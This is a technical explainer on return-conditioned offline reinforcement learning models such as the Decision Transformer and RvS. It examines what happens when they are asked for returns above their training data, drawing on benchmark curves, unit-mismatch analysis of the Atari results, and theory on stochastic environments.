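# Asking return-conditioned sequence models for higher scores than their training data contain

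## How a model is asked for a score

A return-conditioned sequence model is a neural network that learns to act from recordings of past behaviour, each labelled with the score it earned. After training, the network takes a score as input and outputs the actions that tended to come before such a score in the recordings. A user can enter any number, including one higher than every recorded score. The model may not earn the score requested, and it is easy to mistake a report of the requested score for a report of the earned score.

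The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns to act from numerical feedback. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, then takes an action and receives a number, called the reward. In the Atari game Breakout, the state is the picture on the screen, the action is a move of the paddle, and the reward is the points for a broken brick. One game from start to finish is an episode, and its return is the sum of its rewards. The return-to-go at each step is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end. An episode with rewards of 3, 0, 4 and 2 has a return of 9 and returns-to-go of 9, 6, 6 and 2.

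Most agents learn by trial, but offline reinforcement learning algorithms work from previously collected data and gather no more (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020, *Offline Reinforcement Learning*). The data may come from an expert, a beginner or a mixture of players. The behaviour policy is whatever produced the data, and the theory treats it as a probability distribution over actions. The dataset maximum is the highest return of any single recorded episode.

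Many offline methods learn a value function, which estimates the return to expect from a situation or from an action taken in it, and then prefer actions with high estimates. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) suspected that this also favors actions whose estimates are mistakenly high, since an offline method can't try the actions and correct the errors. Their own method uses no value function.

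### The Decision Transformer

A transformer is the network design behind language models such as GPT: it takes in a sequence and predicts what comes next. In the Decision Transformer the sequence consists of returns-to-go, states and actions in strict rotation:

$$\hat R_1,\ s_1,\ a_1,\ \hat R_2,\ s_2,\ a_2,\ \dots \qquad \text{with} \qquad \hat R_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T .$$

Here $s_t$, $a_t$ and $r_t$ are the state, action and reward at step $t$, and $T$ is the last step. The return-to-go comes before the action in the sequence, so the network can use the eventual outcome when it predicts what the player did. This is possible during training because the episode is already over and a program can add up the rewards that followed. Chen and colleagues chose returns-to-go over raw rewards because past rewards don't specify a future outcome. The network uses only the most recent 20 steps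 for most of their simulated robots, 30 for most Atari games and 50 for Pong.

The network is trained to predict the recorded action. For button presses, the loss is cross-entropy, which penalizes the network for giving the recorded action a low probability. For continuous quantities, such as the forces on a robot's joints, the loss is the squared difference between the predicted and recorded values. Gradient descent adjusts the network to reduce this loss, which has no term that rewards a high return. A low-scoring episode counts as much as a high-scoring one because it is an accurate example of how to get a low score.

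The model does not have to be a transformer. In *RvS*, Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) trained a plain two-layer network on the present state and the desired average reward. On the standard simulated-robot tasks, it came close to the Decision Transformer's scores (an average of 54.7 against 57.0, on a scale where 100 is expert performance). The whole family of models shares the conditioning, which is what matters for the question of high requests.

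At test time there are no recorded future rewards to add up, so the user supplies the first number, called the requested return. The network outputs an action, the environment gives a reward, and the program subtracts that reward from the requested return before the next step. If the requested return is 10 and the first reward is 3, the network receives 7 next. The loop repeats until the episode ends, and the total reward collected is the achieved return.

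### What happens to an impossible request

In an example game of four steps, the most a player can earn is 3, then 2, then 4, then 1, for a total of 10. The model plays it perfectly twice, once with a request for 10 and once with a request for 25.

| Step | Number given to the model (request 10) | Number given to the model (request 25) | Reward earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 25 | 3 |
| 2 | 7 | 22 | 2 |
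| 3 | 5 | 20 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 16 | 1 |
| After the end | 0 | 15 | |

The remainder after the last step always equals the requested return minus the achieved return. Here it is at least 15 even with perfect play, and every point the model fails to earn adds to it. The mismatch with the training data also gets proportionally worse as the game goes on. At the first step the model receives 25, where the recordings contain at most 10, and at the last step it receives 16, where they contain at most 1. An impossible request therefore gives the model values outside its training data at every step.

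Modest requests can also cause problems. If the request is 5, perfect play in the first two steps uses up the whole amount, and the model must make two more moves with a return-to-go of zero or less. No recording of a game with only positive rewards contains a move made at such a value. In games with penalties, the return-to-go can also rise, because subtracting a negative reward increases it.

The experimenter chooses how high a score to request. For Breakout and Pong, Chen and colleagues requested roughly the dataset maximum, and for Qbert and Seaquest roughly five times the maximum. For most of the simulated robots they requested an expert's return, but half of that worked better for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner with weaker recordings. Emmons and colleagues tuned the request separately for each task and left open how to choose it without any trials. Requesting scores beyond the data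 has therefore been ordinary practice since the original paper, and experimenters have usually chosen the number because it worked.

### Where the idea came from

Three reports from December 2019 describe the basic method. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed reversing the usual arrangement by making rewards an input, in commands such as "get so much reward within so much time", and actions the output. He already suggested asking for twice the highest cumulative reward ever achieved. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents Using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, built a working version in which the desired return and the remaining time count down during the episode. They capped the desired return in their evaluations because penalties in a moon-landing game could raise it to a level that was unachievable from any state. Kumar, Peng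 and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, independently developed nearly the same algorithm, and described poor episodes as optimal supervision "not for maximizing the reward, but for matching the reward". In all three designs, the agent gathers new episodes between rounds of training. The Decision Transformer dropped that loop and gave the network a longer history as input.

Srivastava and colleagues also wrote down what such a network approximates, and their formula makes the trouble with unseen requests visible. For a dataset with finitely many states and actions one could do without a network and count:

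$$P(a \mid s, d, h) = \frac{\text{recorded segments from } s \text{ with length } h \text{ and total reward } d \text{ that begin with } a}{\text{all recorded segments from } s \text{ with length } h \text{ and total reward } d}$$

In their toy example, one action from the starting state gives a reward of 2 in a single step and another gives 1. A request for 2 selects the first action, and a request for 1 selects the second. No action matches a request for 3, so the fraction becomes zero divided by zero. A neural network used in place of the count still produces an answer, as it would for any number.

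A model may respond well when asked for a higher score than its training data contain. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of an agent hitting a ball. After a few hits at different strengths, it should be able to work out that a higher speed, even one it has never produced, takes a harder hit. That seems right for a ball, where hitting harder produces more speed, but it is much less obvious for a game in which a higher score needs a different plan. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes a return far above the data as "an extrapolation request", which the training objective does not constrain. Kumar and colleagues thought the policies from their own method might or might not generalize to larger returns.

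### Four senses of "beyond the data"

Using one phrase for four different score levels causes much confusion. Imagine a game with two connected rooms and three recorded episodes. The first episode earned 8 points in the first room and 1 in the second, the next earned 2 and 5, and the last earned 1 and 1. Their returns are 9, 7 and 2, so the average is 6 and the dataset maximum is 9. The game also has a lever that nobody pulled in the recordings, and a perfect player who used it could earn 20.

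A return of 8 is above the average episode's. One recording already has a higher return, so a model can reach 8 by copying the better player. Doing this from messy data is an achievement, but most of it comes from selecting the better episodes. Chen and colleagues compared three methods on recordings of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, made during its training. Imitating every episode scored 27.6, imitating only the top tenth scored 70.6, and the Decision Transformer scored 82.7.

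A return of 13 is higher than that of any recorded episode, but the recordings contain every action needed to reach it. The model would have to play the first room like the player who earned 8 there, and the second like the player who earned 5. Joining good parts of different episodes in this way is called stitching. The subtraction rule can help. If the model is asked for 13 and earns 8 in the first room, it enters the second room with a request of 5, which the recordings include. But no recording shows how to act at the first step, when the request is still 13.

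Chen and colleagues observed some stitching in a small experiment on shortest paths. They trained a model on 1,000 random walks through a network of 20 points, and 15.8% of the paths it generated were original, pieced together from parts of different walks. The requested returns came from the model's own predictions, which the experimenters tilted towards shorter paths, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if someone simply asked for a record score.

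A return of 17 is above anything that stitching could yield, since the best combination of recorded parts gives 13. Reaching 17 requires the lever, and the model would have to produce an action in a situation for which it has no example. Finally, a return of 25 is above what the environment allows. The model can still be asked for it, but only returns in the first three senses can be achieved.

In real tasks, the highest return in the dataset is easy to look up, but the best stitched return is usually unknown, and the environment's limit is often unknown too. When a model beats the best episode in the dataset, the score alone doesn't show whether it stitched together parts of different episodes or found something new.

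### Reading a plot of requested against achieved return

The standard plot puts the requested return on the horizontal axis and the achieved return on the vertical axis. Points on the diagonal line mark cases where the model earns exactly what the user asked for. *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds a line at the dataset maximum, which is useful in any such plot. It is best to compare each point with that maximum on both axes, since its horizontal position shows whether the request went beyond the data and its vertical position shows whether the achieved return did.

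Points above the diagonal mean that the model earned more than the request. In a maze task, Pei and colleagues requested 10, 40 and 80, and the example runs earned 37.80, 46.85 and 80.16. The model overshot the two lower requests, the first by a large margin. All three scores are far below the task's maximum of 300, since an episode has 300 steps and the reward is at most 1 per step.

Beyond the dataset maximum, the curve of achieved return against requested return can keep rising, fall, or level off. Some curves are flat throughout. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) documents such a case on HalfCheetah, where several variants of the Decision Transformer barely responded to the request. This can happen when the state alone is enough to predict the recorded action, because the network can then lower its training error without using the return-to-go. Kumar and colleagues and Srivastava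 and colleagues both encountered this problem early on and changed their network architectures to give the request more influence.

These plots can mislead because the curve usually shows an average over many episodes, whereas the dataset maximum is one episode, possibly a lucky one. A single good run above the maximum is therefore only weak evidence that the model has improved on its data, but an average above it is strong evidence. The scale can also mislead. Scores for the simulated robots commonly set a random player at 0 and an expert at 100, regardless of what a given dataset contains, so a score of 108 does not exceed the data if the recordings include experts who did as well.

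Pei and colleagues delete the highest-scoring episodes before training. Otherwise, a model might fail to exceed the dataset maximum only because the environment allows no higher score. After the deletion, higher scores than those in the training data are certainly possible, because a player has already achieved them.

### Maximizers and satisficers

A maximizer is an agent that picks whatever it expects to score highest, while a satisficer aims only for a score that is good enough.

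On the plot, a satisficer that treats the requested score as good enough would follow the diagonal as far as its abilities allow. A maximizer would produce a flat line at the highest score it can reach, whatever the request. A model that ignores the request and imitates the average player would also produce a flat line, though a lower one, so a flat line alone doesn't prove that a model is a maximizer.

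An agent built to hit a target score can also act as a maximizer when the target is too high. Pei and colleagues' system generates several candidate actions, estimates the value of each, and takes the one whose estimate is closest to the requested score. They prove that this rule picks the best candidate if the estimates are exact and the request exceeds all of them. The proof does not apply to the Decision Transformer, which does not compare values. Its response to an impossible request depends on how the network generalizes.

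## Measured curves of requested and achieved return

An experimenter can measure how a trained model responds to an impossible request by asking it for many different returns. Chen and colleagues did this on four Atari games and on robot tasks from D4RL, a public collection of recorded episodes. For the robot tasks, they used the "medium-replay" recordings, which contain everything an agent did while learning to perform at a medium level, including its early failures.

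### Where the Decision Transformer leaves the diagonal

In every task, the requested and achieved returns rose together. On Pong, HalfCheetah and Walker (a simulated two-legged walker), the achieved returns almost exactly matched the requested returns. On some games, including Seaquest, Chen and colleagues also requested returns above the dataset maximum, and they interpreted the results as a sign that the model can sometimes extrapolate.

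Benchmark scores on the same robot recordings show that, at high requests, each curve falls well below the diagonal where achieved return equals requested return. The HalfCheetah model achieved 36.6 when asked for about 50, and the Hopper and Walker models achieved 82.7 and 66.6 when asked for about 100, which is an expert's score.

The paper's supplement reports scores for the game Qbert at two requested returns. On a scale where 100 is a professional player's score, the model scored 15.4 when asked for 2,500 and 25.1 when asked for 14,000. The spread across three training runs was 11.4 for the lower request and 18.1 for the higher one, so the difference may be noise. Chen and colleagues judged that changing the request made no significant difference, and the scores are consistent with a plateau.

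Decision Transformer tried requests of one, three and five times the dataset maximum in each Atari game before settling on a request. Its released code uses 14,000 for Qbert, which is about 28 times the maximum. Such excessive requests do no harm where the curve is flat.

### What happened in Seaquest

The Seaquest claim is easy to misread as saying that the model outplayed its training data. Anything the model did beyond that data was at a very low level of play. It averaged 1,129 game points, compared with 68 for random play and 42,055 for a professional player. That is a score of 2.5 on a scale where the professional scores 100.

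It is also doubtful that the model beat its data, because its score of 1,129 and the dataset maximum are probably in different units. The request of 1,450 was about five times the maximum, which puts the maximum near 290, and 1,129 is almost four times that number. The dataset consists of logs of DQN, an early game-playing agent, recorded while it was learning. According to Tatematsu and Wachi (2025), in *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer*, the rewards in these logs lie between −1 and 1, because the logging clipped every larger reward to 1. The code that Chen and colleagues released calculates dataset returns by adding up these stored rewards, but it calculates test returns by adding up the game's own points.

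| Game | Dataset maximum (stored rewards) | Decision Transformer's average (game points) | Plain imitation's average (game points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | about 90 | 76.9 | 40.9 |
| Qbert | about 500 | 2,215.8 | 2,464.1 |
| Pong | about 20 | 17.1 | 9.7 |
| Seaquest | about 290 | 1,129.3 | 968.6 |

Plain imitation copies all the recorded play, good and bad, and receives no request, so its average should not far exceed the best recorded episode. If all the columns used the same unit, its average would be nearly five times the best recorded return in Qbert and more than three times the best in Seaquest. The discrepancy arises because the recorded returns use clipped rewards and the achieved scores do not. The lowest-scoring target in Seaquest is worth 20 points, so the model's 1,129 points can come from at most 56 rewarded steps, whereas the best recording has about 290. By this count,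 the model achieved at most a fifth of the best recorded return.

The clipping also distorts the request. A hit that lowers the return-to-go by 1 in the recordings lowers it by at least 20 in a test. The number 1,450 is far outside the range the network received in training, but it is a modest game score. Pong is the only one of the four games in which every point counts as 1, so clipping changes nothing there, and its achieved return followed the request almost perfectly.

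The tests also differed from the recordings in how the game handled actions. Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2020), in *DQN Replay Dataset*, explain that during the recordings the game had a 25% chance at every step of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. Chen and colleagues' code switches this off in tests, so an equally skilled player would probably score higher in a test than in the recordings. *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) also reports training with the repeated actions and testing without them, following two other studies. Given these mismatches, the Seaquest result shows only that the model kept playing about as well as before when asked for returns above its training range. It leaves open whether the model can achieve a return higher than those in the data.

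### Comparison with copying the best players

If the curve goes flat at high requested returns, the model may simply be imitating the better recorded players. One way to check is to compare it with percentile behaviour cloning, which imitates only the top-scoring episodes, without being given a requested return.

On the D4RL tasks, the Decision Transformer scores about the same as imitation of the highest-return tenth of the recordings. Chen and colleagues report averages of 56.1 and 56.7, respectively. Emmons and colleagues built and carefully tuned their own version of this filtered imitation, which averaged 56.2 over twelve robot datasets, compared with 57.0 for the Decision Transformer. The simplest reading of these near-ties is that requesting a high return works as a filter on the recordings.

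In Atari the filter does much worse. Imitating the top tenth earned 10.0 points in Breakout against the Decision Transformer's 76.9, and −20.3 in Pong against 17.1, where −21 means losing every point. This is probably due to a shortage of data, since Chen and colleagues trained on 500,000 steps per game, 1% of the full logs, and the filter discards most of that. Imitating everything beat imitating the top tenth in all four games. The Decision Transformer can learn what the screen means and how the paddle moves from both bad and good episodes, then use the requested return to choose how well to play. This advantage does not require scoring above the best recording. It also does not appear in every game, and in Qbert the Decision Transformer did slightly worse than plain imitation.

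Key-to-Door, a small puzzle in Chen and colleagues' paper, shows the same advantage more cleanly. The agent moves from a room with a key through an empty room to a room with a door, where it earns a reward only if it picked up the key. Random play succeeds 3.1% of the time, so about 30 of the 1,000 random episodes used for training would have been successes. The Decision Transformer trained on them succeeded 71.8% of the time. It did far better than the average episode but could not exceed the best ones, since a success already earns the maximum reward.

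Filtering can also work better than requesting a high return. In AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze, a model that Emmons and colleagues trained to imitate only the successful episodes reached the goal in 41.4% of trials on average. When asked for success, the Decision Transformer reached the goal in 19.8% of trials and their own two-layer network in 25.6%. So requesting the best recorded return doesn't guarantee behaviour as good as in the episodes that earned it.

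### A curve with a step in it

Emmons and colleagues also varied the requested return for RvS, their two-layer network. They trained it on data from two Walker policies, one mediocre and one expert. The achieved returns clustered at two levels, one for each policy. Raising the requested return from 100 to 110 raised the achieved return from 70 to 105. A smooth curve would have suggested that the network had learned to perform at any level between the two policies.

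They concluded that the network acts like a filter, copying one group of demonstrations or the other, and can't interpolate between them. This matters for high requests because the step between the two is abrupt, and its location isn't obvious beforehand. Raising the request by 10 points raised the achieved return by 35. The network reached the expert's level only when the request was somewhat above the expert's typical return.

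After tuning, the requested returns were 110 for datasets that included an expert, 90 for some of the weaker Walker and Hopper datasets, 60 for another, and 40 for HalfCheetah without an expert. The list doesn't include each dataset's maximum return, so readers can't tell which requests exceeded it.

### Curves that collapse

Tuning the requested return requires trials in the real environment, which offline reinforcement learning is meant to avoid. In *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022) examined what happens without this tuning. In the typical failure they describe, the achieved return follows the request up to about the dataset maximum and then falls steeply.

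RvS's achieved return dropped at high requested returns when it was trained on the Walker medium-replay dataset, but not when the data came from a fixed medium-level policy or from a medium-level policy and an expert together. The Decision Transformer's curve stayed flat on all three datasets.

Nguyen and colleagues requested an expert's return on every dataset. Comparing their benchmark results with those of Emmons and colleagues shows how much return is lost when the request is not tuned. The table omits datasets that include expert trajectories, because an expert's return is not unusual in them.

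| Recordings | RvS with a tuned request | RvS asked for an expert's return | Decision Transformer asked for an expert's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 41.6 (request 40) | 16.2 | 42.5 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 38.0 (request 40) | −0.4 | 34.5 |
| Hopper, medium | 60.2 (request 60) | 56.6 | 59.9 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 73.5 (request 90) | 87.7 | 56.4 |
| Walker, medium | 71.7 (request 90) | 73.3 | 71.5 |
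| Walker, medium-replay | 60.6 (request 90) | 54.0 | 53.4 |

The clear case of collapse is RvS on HalfCheetah. It performed about as well as its training data would suggest when asked for a return of 40, but when asked for 100 it scored slightly below 0, the score of a random policy. The Decision Transformer's score dropped little or not at all under the same excessive request.

The pattern is less consistent in the other rows. On Hopper medium-replay, RvS did better with the higher request, and far better than the Decision Transformer. On Walker medium-replay, the dataset that Nguyen and colleagues used to illustrate the collapse, RvS at an expert's return still matched the Decision Transformer. A curve that stays flat as the requested return rises avoids the collapse, but the achieved return can still be disappointing. The two RvS columns come from separate training runs by different groups,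 so small differences between them mean little.

### Why one network stays flat and another fails

The data partly explains the collapse. Medium-replay recordings consist mostly of poor episodes, and Nguyen and colleagues argue that the few good ones are not enough for the network to learn how to handle high requests. This fits the Walker results, where only the worst of the three datasets produced a collapse. But the data can't be the only cause, since the Decision Transformer trained on the same recordings and didn't collapse.

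Their other explanation is how the request enters the network. In the Decision Transformer, the return-to-go is a separate item in the sequence. A transformer uses attention to compute how much weight to give each item, and it can give little weight to a return-to-go unlike any in the training data. RvS receives the state and the request together as a single list of numbers, and every number affects the output.

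To test this, Nguyen and colleagues altered the Decision Transformer to combine each state and its return-to-go into one item. Averaged over ten training runs, the altered model followed the request closely until the request left the range of the data, then deteriorated quickly. This is good evidence that the request's place in the input matters, but weaker evidence for the part about attention, because merging the two inputs may change other things as well. For instance, a very large return-to-go could leave the state with little influence on the model's output.

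Chen and colleagues' released code contains another likely cause of flatness, at least for Atari. Before the transformer receives the return-to-go, the code multiplies it by 128 learned numbers, adds an offset to each result, and applies tanh, a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Leaving the offset aside, if one of the learned numbers is 0.01, a request for 90 becomes 0.716, a request for 300 becomes 0.995, and a request for 3,000 becomes 1.000. Beyond some point, raising the request barely changes the network's input. For the robots, Chen and colleagues instead rescaled the results to a standard size, which may have a similar effect. RvS has no such step, so doubling the request doubles the number the network receives.

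If this is right, some plateaus are weak evidence about what the model has learned. The network can't respond differently to a high request and an absurdly high one because it receives the same input for both.

### Training a plateau on purpose

Nguyen and colleagues regarded the ideal curve, a diagonal that continues to an expert's return, as hard or even impossible to get from poor data. They aimed for a plateau instead, so that asking for too much would do no harm. Their remedy has two parts, and the first changes how often the network trains on each episode. They sort the episodes into 20 bins by return and choose a bin with probability

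$$P(b)\ \propto\ \frac{f_b}{f_b+\lambda}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{R_{\max}-\bar R_b}{\kappa}\right),$$

where $f_b$ is the share of all episodes that fall in bin $b$, $\bar R_b$ is the average return in the bin, and $R_{\max}$ is the dataset maximum. The exponential favors bins near the maximum. The fraction holds back bins with very few episodes, so that the network doesn't train on the same handful over and over. For the robots they set $\lambda$ to 0.01 and $\kappa$ to the gap between the maximum and the 90th percentile of returns.

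Suppose the maximum is 100 and the 90th percentile is 60, so that $\kappa$ is 40. A top bin with 0.1% of the episodes gets a weight of about 0.09, and a bin with 30% of the episodes and an average of 20 gets about 0.13. The lower-scoring bin still comes up more often, but each episode in the top bin is about 200 times as likely to be chosen as one in the lower-scoring bin.

Reweighting alone doesn't prevent the collapse. On the Walker data, the reweighted model improved at high requested returns, but its performance still fell quickly when the request exceeded the highest return in the dataset.

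The other part of the remedy trains the network on those requests directly. During training, Nguyen and colleagues take the episodes in the top 5% by return and add a random amount to every return-to-go, always enough to raise the starting value to at least the dataset maximum. They then penalize the network for departing from the recorded actions. If the maximum is 5,000 and an episode earned 4,500, they add between 500 and about 3,960. The network thus learns to respond to any request from 5,000 to about 8,460 with the actions that earned 4,500.

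When asked for an expert's return on HalfCheetah medium-replay, RvS scored −0.4 without reweighting and the penalty, and 40.4 with both. Its average over nine robot datasets rose from 64.6 to 76.5. On Walker medium-replay, its score rose from 54.0 to 61.2 with reweighting alone, 62.0 with the penalty alone, and 72.8 with both.

Nguyen and colleagues also applied the penalty to all episodes instead of the top 5%. The results on the medium-replay recordings were poor because the network learned to respond to very high requests with the actions of bad players. The height of a trained plateau therefore depends on whose actions the designer pairs with high requested returns.

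A simpler safeguard is to replace every excessive request with the dataset maximum. This worked for RvS on two of the three Walker datasets, but on the third, requesting 80% of the maximum worked better. Nguyen and colleagues also objected that a cap would rule out extrapolation, whereas their penalty only discourages it. As evidence, they reported that their model achieved returns much higher than the best in the dataset in Qbert and Seaquest.

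That evidence probably has the same problem with units as the original Seaquest claim. The experiments used the same logs and requests, with code based largely on that of Chen and colleagues and of Emmons and colleagues. On Seaquest, the model scored 1.4 on the scale where a professional scores 100, and plain imitation scored 2.1. A model that plays worse than an imitator of average play is unlikely to have surpassed the best episode in the imitator's training data.

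### How far to trust the curves

Apart from those two Atari results, these sweeps offer little evidence that achieved return keeps rising once the requested return passes the dataset maximum. The evidence for plateaus and collapses is stronger but still thin. For example, the Walker curves that Nguyen and colleagues used to contrast RvS with the Decision Transformer show one training run of each. Study after study uses the same three robots and four games, so some of the agreement between papers reflects their shared test environments, such as HalfCheetah.

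Results also vary a lot between training runs. Chen and colleagues got 82.7 from the Decision Transformer on Hopper medium-replay. Nguyen and colleagues used the same kind of model and request and got 56.4, with a spread of 20.1 across ten runs. This 26-point gap, with no change in the request, is larger than many of the rises and falls one might want to interpret in a curve.

Even a curve that reliably rose beyond the data would need interpretation. In *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, Joseph Bloom trained a single-layer model, small enough to analyze in detail, to move through a grid with wandering obstacles. Reaching the goal scores up to 1, with less for slower arrivals, a collision scores −1, and an episode that ends with neither scores 0. The curve of requested against achieved return is S-shaped. The model reliably fails when asked for −1, mostly survives without reaching the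 goal when asked for 0, and reliably succeeds when asked for something near 1. For requests between these values, the achieved return is far from the requested one. The training data contain no returns-to-go between −1 and 0 and few low positive ones, so the S shape partly reflects which returns the model had examples of.

In this model, the return-to-go is a single number that scales a fixed vector, and that vector favors moving forward over turning right. Requesting a higher return therefore strengthens the preference for moving forward. In a game where doing more of the same thing earns more points, a network like this could score higher than its training data without having learned anything about how to do so.

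Bloom made a similar point when a reader asked about Seaquest. He replied that an earlier model of his had also seemed to extrapolate, but it wasn't clear to him that this was more than a coincidence. Some functions that fit the training data will happen to continue in the right direction for a particular game. He said he would take a renewed interest if a model developed qualitatively different behaviour when asked for returns outside its training range. The sweeps of Chen, Emmons and Nguyen and their colleagues don't show whether this happens, because they record only the score, not how the model earned it.

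## What the mathematics says about unseen returns

A measured curve depends both on what the recordings contain and on how well one network learned from them. In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) separated the two by imagining a network that learns perfectly, with unlimited recordings and enough flexibility to fit any pattern. They then worked out which actions it takes and how much return it earns.

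### The ideal conditioned model

Let $\beta(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the behaviour policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, and let $g$ be the return-to-go. The training loss is lowest when the network gives each action the share it has among recorded moments with the same $s$ and $g$. Srivastava and colleagues' counting formula estimates this share from a finite dataset. With unlimited data, it follows from two ways of writing the probability that the behaviour policy takes $a$ and then earns $g$:

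$$P(a \mid s, g)\,P(g \mid s) \;=\; \beta(a \mid s)\,P(g \mid s, a).$$

Dividing both sides by $P(g \mid s)$ gives Bayes' rule, and with it the ideal model:

$$\pi(a \mid s, g) \;=\; \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)} .$$

Suppose the behaviour policy goes left 80% of the time and right 20%. It earns a return of 10 after 5% of left turns and 40% of right turns, or in 12% of all episodes (4% by going left and 8% by going right). A model asked for 10 goes right with probability 0.2 × 0.40 / 0.12, or two thirds, which is more than three times as often as the behaviour policy does.

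The fraction in the formula can only rescale the probabilities that the behaviour policy $\beta$ already gives to actions. In the two-room game, $\beta$ is zero for the lever that nobody pulled, so the ideal model never pulls it when asked for a return that the behaviour policy can earn.

Suppose the user asks for a return of 12, which the behaviour policy never earns by either route. The result is 0/0, as in the counting formula. The training loss doesn't determine how a network responds to this request, because it adds up errors over recorded moments and none of them has a return-to-go of 12. Two networks with exactly the same loss could respond in opposite ways because they generalize differently.

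A return can also be missing from a dataset by chance. If the behaviour policy earns a return of 12 once in 1,000 episodes on average, a dataset of 1,000 episodes has a 37% chance of containing no example. The formula still has a definite answer for that return, but the dataset gives no direct estimate of it, so the network has to generalize here too.

### When the model earns what the user requests

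The main theorem of Brandfonbrener and colleagues concerns games of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, so no return can exceed $H$. Under three conditions, it compares the requested return with the average return the ideal model achieves.

- **Return coverage.** From every starting state, the behaviour policy must earn the requested return with probability at least $\alpha$, which has to be above zero. This excludes every return that the recorded players could not earn.
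- **Near-determinism.** At each step, the reward and the next state may differ from their usual values with probability at most $\epsilon$. This excludes most games with dice, shuffled cards or unpredictable opponents, although the starting position may be random.
- **Consistent requests.** The request must fall by exactly the reward received, as it does in the Decision Transformer. This excludes systems that pick a new target partway through an episode.

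If all three hold, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{requested return}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{achieved return}] \;\le\; \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2 .$$

For a game of 20 steps with $\epsilon$ = 0.0001 and $\alpha$ = 0.1, the achieved return falls short by at most 0.48. If $\alpha$ is only 0.001, the bound rises to about 40, which is twice the highest possible return, so it places no useful limit on the shortfall. The Atari recordings are even further from the theorem's conditions because their randomly repeated actions put $\epsilon$ at about 0.25. At that value, the bound exceeds the highest possible return in any game of two steps or more. A model may still do well on such data, since the bound describes the worst case, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

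In a fully deterministic game, $\epsilon$ is zero, so the shortfall is zero for every return with positive coverage, however rare. One corollary is that the ideal model plays optimally in such a game if the behaviour policy sometimes earns the optimal return and the user requests exactly that return. Another is that in a near-deterministic game, some request brings the model within $\epsilon(1/\alpha + 3)H^2$ of optimal play, but the user has to know which request that is.

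In a deterministic game, multiplying the formula over all the steps of an episode gives the ideal model's probability of the whole sequence of actions. Almost all the factors cancel, so this equals the behaviour policy's probability of the sequence divided by $\alpha$ if the sequence earns the requested return, and zero if it doesn't. The ideal model therefore replays the episodes that earned the requested return, in the proportions in which the behaviour policy produced them.

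The theorem guarantees the optimal return only where the behaviour policy could already earn it in a single episode. For a return that the policy can't earn, $\alpha$ is zero and the bound is infinite, so the theorem gives no guarantee when a model is asked for that return.

### Asking for luck

A hypothetical one-step game has two buttons. The safe button always gives a return of 0.9. The gamble gives a return of 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The behaviour policy presses each button half the time.

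A user who wants the best score might request 1, the dataset maximum. Only the gamble can return 1, so the ideal model always gambles and gets 0.1 on average. If the user requests 0.9 instead, the model always presses the safe button and gets 0.9, nine times the average return from requesting 1.

The formula ranks actions by how often they preceded the requested return, whether they achieved it reliably or by luck. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the result as choosing actions with a high upper tail of returns instead of a high average. In the two-button game, $\alpha$ is 0.05 and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, so the theorem's bound is 2.2, which exceeds the game's maximum return.

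A better request solves the problem here, but one isn't always available. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example in which both buttons return either 1 or 0. With $\epsilon$ = 0.1, the good button returns 1 nine times out of ten, but the behaviour policy presses it only 10% of the time. The bad button returns 1 only one time in ten, and the behaviour policy presses it the other 90% of the time. Each button therefore produces a return of 1 in 9% of all recordings. A model asked for 1 presses them equally often and averages 0.5, although the good button alone would average 0.9. The only other recorded return is 0, and a model asked for 0 presses the bad button almost every time.

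These calculations already assume unlimited data, so collecting more recordings would not help. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) tested this with trained networks on a simplified version of 2048, a sliding-tile puzzle in which new tiles appear at random. The model wins and earns 1 if it creates a tile worth 128, and otherwise earns 0. The Decision Transformer won only about 60% of its games, and increasing its training data from 250,000 to 5 million steps didn't improve its performance.

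### Replacing returns with averages

Paster and colleagues also proved that a conditioned model can reliably reach a goal if and only if learning that a recorded episode reached it reveals nothing about how chance events turned out beyond what the earlier states and actions already show. In the two-button game, "used a strategy that earns 0.9 on average" meets this condition, but "earned 1" does not, because it reveals that the gamble paid off.

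Their remedy, ESPER, relabels the recordings with goals of this second sort. One network groups the episodes into clusters that help predict the player's actions. A second network tries to predict the environment's next state from the cluster, and training penalizes the first network when the second succeeds. The clusters therefore reflect how the player acted rather than the player's luck. ESPER then estimates the average return of each cluster and trains an ordinary Decision Transformer on these averages in place of the actual returns.

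Paster and colleagues compared it with the Decision Transformer and with Conservative Q-Learning, an offline method that learns a value function and keeps its estimates low for actions the data don't support. The table shows average returns, with each conditioned model given the request that worked best for it. The highest possible average is 1 in every task.

| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-Learning | ESPER |
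|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling with three actions | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against an opponent that sometimes neglects one column | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| Simplified 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

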